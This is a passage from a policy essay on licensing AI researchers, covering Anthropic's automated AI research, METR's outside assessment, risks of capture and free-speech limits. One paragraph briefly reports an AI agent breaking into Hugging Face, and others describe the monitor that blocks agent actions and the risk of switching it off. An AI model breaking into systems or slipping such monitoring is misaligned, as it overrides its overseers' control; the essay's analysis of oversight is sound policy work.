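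In August 2026 Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5. These are Anthropic's own measurements, based on internal records such as Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company acknowledges that there is no standard method for measuring this and that using AI to rate AI's work is risky.

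The one outside check has been an 11-week investigation by METR. It found that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an error range of 1.5 to 2.8, and that most of the acceleration was due to AI. Human researchers were still in control and mainly used AI as an assistant. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative, so readers cannot check much of this. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the acceleration could help others go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

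Staff told METR that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. This is the least reliable of these figures because it comes from informal polls and interviews. In May, METR (2026) had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions.

If the figures are roughly right, a licence examination modelled on the old one for software engineers would test programming, a skill that is going out of use. One Anthropic employee said they had not written any code for about five months. The remaining work is choosing which experiments to run, deciding which results to trust and noticing when an agent has gone wrong. Examiners would have to test these skills, which are harder to assess than programming.

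AI models may take over even this kind of judgement. Anthropic picked 129 moments from real research sessions because the researcher had gone off in an unhelpful direction, and asked its models what they would have done next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, preferred the best model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had chosen well, Claude preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

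Automation could also make vetting more attractive in one respect, if it leaves fewer, more powerful researchers. Suppose 1,000 people have access to a frontier system, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of misusing it. If AI agents allow the laboratory to manage with 100 people, each with ten times the influence, the expected damage is the same, but the board has a tenth as many people to examine. It can spend much longer on each of them, and it will wrongly reject fewer fit people in total.

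It also weakens one of the main arguments for a licensed profession. Strümke and colleagues hoped that a shared code would let developers refuse harmful work together. In the earlier example, a company had a 0.3% chance of finding five willing developers among 100, but a 63% chance of finding one. If agents let one developer do the work of five, the company would need only one. Similarly, a plot inside a laboratory would no longer need accomplices who might report it.

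Agents can also do things that no person intended, as they did when OpenAI's broke into Hugging Face. Vetting the engineer who starts an agent does not reveal how the agent will behave. About 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform in August. The company says an automatic monitor checks every action beforehand and blocks about one in 47,000. With more than a billion decisions that month, that comes to over 21,000 blocked actions. Another automatic system flags about 100,000 records of agents' work each week, and people see about 50 of them.

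The employees who read those 50 records, and those who can change the monitor's settings, have more control over the agents than most programmers do, so it would be sensible to license them first. Anyone able to switch off the monitor could leave thousands of agents unsupervised, and could do as much harm through carelessness as through disloyalty.

AI agents that can do research also make it easier to work without a licence. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of its agents an open problem in AI safety: how well a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers had spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents closed 97% of the gap in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models. Still, $18,000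 is less than many researchers earn in two months. If open-weight models reach this level, someone who was refused a licence could use a team of agents, which would not need licences, to do the research.

At AL5, almost nobody would be left to license. A personal licence would make sense only for the people who decide whether to start the system, how much computing power it gets and when to stop it. Many of them would be executives, whom most proposals for licensing developers leave out.

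### Who would control admission

Wheeler's main complaint is about power. He writes that a licence is "an act of exclusion", since nobody may do the work without one. The FCC oversees more than three million radio licences. Congress and the regulators expected broadcasters to promote competition, fairness and a diversity of voices in return for their licences. The industry persuaded them to relax or drop many of those duties. In his experience, licences ended up protecting the businesses that held them. It makes him suspicious that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Brad Smith of Microsoft were among those who asked for AI licences.

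He was writing about companies, and only part of his argument applies to individuals. Only one station in a city can use a given radio frequency, but one engineer's licence does not prevent anyone else from getting one. The licence also belongs to the engineer, not her employer, so she could take it to a new, competing company. A company may ask to be licensed in the hope of keeping rivals out, but it has less reason to ask for a law that limits whom it can hire and helps its engineers refuse orders.

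Licensing individuals also carries a risk of capture, through the rules for admission. A board would probably have to recruit its examiners from the large laboratories, and they might sincerely believe that only their own laboratory's methods were safe. A requirement for supervised experience would be worse. American software engineers seeking a licence usually needed four years under a licensed engineer. Under a similar rule for AI, a newcomer could qualify only by working for an existing laboratory, because a start-up without a licensed employee could not provide that experience.

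In their 2023 essay *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a broader case against licensing. They opposed restricting the most advanced models to a few licensed companies, a policy patterned on nuclear non-proliferation. They thought governments could not enforce such a rule, and that it would concentrate power in the companies that already had the models.

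These two objections conflict, because a rule that nobody obeys cannot stifle competition much. But both can be partly true if honest people obey and dishonest people don't. Suppose that 1,000 people want to work with a risky model and 10 of them mean harm. A licence might deter 90% of the honest people but only half of the others, leaving 99 honest people and five dangerous ones. The share of dangerous users has risen from 1% to nearly 5%, but their number has halved. The licence has helped if the danger depends only on how many dangerous people use the model, but it may have made things worse if the 891 honest people who gave up would have found the model's faults or built defences against it.

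Outside researchers are the clearest example of people a licence could shut out. METR's investigators needed access to unreleased systems, and an access licence would probably have to cover them too. If examiners from the laboratories could refuse researchers a licence, the companies would gain a say over who may inspect their work. Lawmakers could avoid this by giving outside evaluators and academics their own route to a licence, with no laboratory staff on the panel.

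The burden of applying would also fall unevenly. A large company can pay for courses, fill in the forms and find other work for a recruit while she waits, but a self-taught programmer has no such help, and neither does a student whose university has no frontier project. Licensing reduces the number of people who enter other occupations, and in AI those kept out would include people with unusual backgrounds, whom examiners find hardest to assess.

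Supporters of company licences reply that the rules can vary with the risk. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Licensing for a Better Future*, written with the youth organisation Encode Justice, backs a tiered federal scheme similar to the Blumenthal–Hawley framework to address both present harms and possible catastrophes. Tiers would also suit licences for individuals, because if only people with access to unreleased weights or very large training runs needed one, nearly all students and start-up employees could work without it. But a tier for the most capable systems would still leave staff at the established laboratories with the most influence over who may join them.

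Wheeler would set standards for the effects of AI, whoever made it, and create an agency to enforce them. His example is Tickle Me Elmo, a battery-powered toy that had to meet the FCC's limit on radio emissions regardless of who designed it. The advantage of such a standard for AI is that it would apply to an unlicensed programmer with an open model as well as to a large company. (Google, Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings, which says donors did not influence the article.) The method works for toys because officials can test them before they go on sale and a faulty one does little damage. It is less reassuring for a model that might cause harm while the laboratory is still training it.

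### Free speech

The First Amendment to the US constitution protects speech, and researchers do much of their work by writing and talking. Mark and Scher examined which restrictions on AI American courts would probably uphold. They considered licences for models and secrecy rules for research, but not licences for people. Scher works at MIRI, which wants to halt the development of superhuman AI, so he has reason to hope that restrictions would survive, but he and Mark openly acknowledge the obstacles.

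Courts are most hostile to prior restraints, which are orders that forbid someone to publish something before she has done so. Mark and Scher distinguish two kinds. A classic prior restraint bans publication outright, and the government must show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. In 1971 the government failed to meet this standard when it tried to stop the New York Times from publishing the Pentagon Papers. In 1979 a judge forbade The Progressive, a magazine, to print an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but the case ended before a higher court could rule because a newspaper published similar information.

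An administrative prior restraint makes people get permission first, as a licence does. The courts may accept it if it has four safeguards:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- a right to go to court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal.

According to Mark and Scher, secrecy rules for AI research would be a classic restraint and hard to defend without firm evidence of the danger. A licence to release a model would at most be an administrative restraint.

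Whether a licence for individuals would survive a free-speech challenge depends on what it allows them to do. Mark and Scher think that model weights are probably not protected speech, since they are instructions to a machine and nobody discusses trillions of numbers one by one. A licence to handle weights should therefore be fairly safe from such a challenge. Training algorithms are more likely to count as speech, because people write, read and argue about them. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, who had written an encryption program, challenged a rule that required him to get a licence before he could publish or teach it. A federal court agreed that his code was speech, but the Supreme Court never ruled on his case, so the question is still open.

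On this reasoning, courts would probably strike down a law that required a licence to publish a paper or teach a course on AI, but a law covering access to weights and large training runs would have a good chance of being upheld. The narrow definition of a contributor would therefore also be the easiest to defend in court.

The four safeguards would rule out some kinds of vetting even for that narrow group, if a court decided that their work was protected. "Good character" is a vague standard, and the courts distrust licensing laws that leave everything to an official's discretion. The test for security clearances in Oppenheimer's time counted doubt against the employee, which reverses the fourth safeguard. A board that refused someone because she favoured open models, or because she thought AI should stop, would be judging her opinions. Mark and Scher explain that restrictions based on what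 people say must be narrowly drawn and serve a compelling purpose, a test that few laws pass.

National security can be such a purpose. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on helping terrorist organisations, even for people who only wanted to teach those groups how to settle conflicts peacefully. The government did not have to prove that an attack was imminent. Mark and Scher conclude that judges might accept restrictions to prevent AI from helping someone make a biological weapon, but might find the risk of losing control of AI too speculative.

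The closest precedent to a licence for people is *Vartuli*, in which an appeal court upheld a requirement for sellers of software that gave trading advice to register with the commodity markets regulator. Registration is milder than vetting, and Guha, Ho and colleagues (2024) treat it as a separate option from licensing in their law review article on the main proposals for regulating AI in the United States. Inspectors could use a register of everyone with access to frontier weights to identify whom to question after a leak, and it would shut nobody out. The government would need to protect the register carefully, because it would also list the people whom foreign spies would most like to recruit.

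Mark and Scher expect the courts to reject a major new power that an agency claimed for itself, so Congress would have to pass a law before any agency could license AI researchers. They also worry that agencies make rules too slowly for AI. The licensing examination for American software engineers took about three years to update, and a three-year-old syllabus for frontier AI would not include agents that lead research.

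The law would also have to deal with people who already do the work. Mark and Scher advise lawmakers to specify what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins, so that it can't claim the government has taken away something it already had. An engineer who has worked on frontier models for five years would have a similar complaint if a new board dismissed her without a hearing. Lawmakers could easily avoid this by licensing existing staff automatically, much as Texas excused experienced software engineers from its examinations. The employees of today's laboratories would then become the first members of the profession without anyone having judged whether they were fit, and they would probably examine everyone who came after them.
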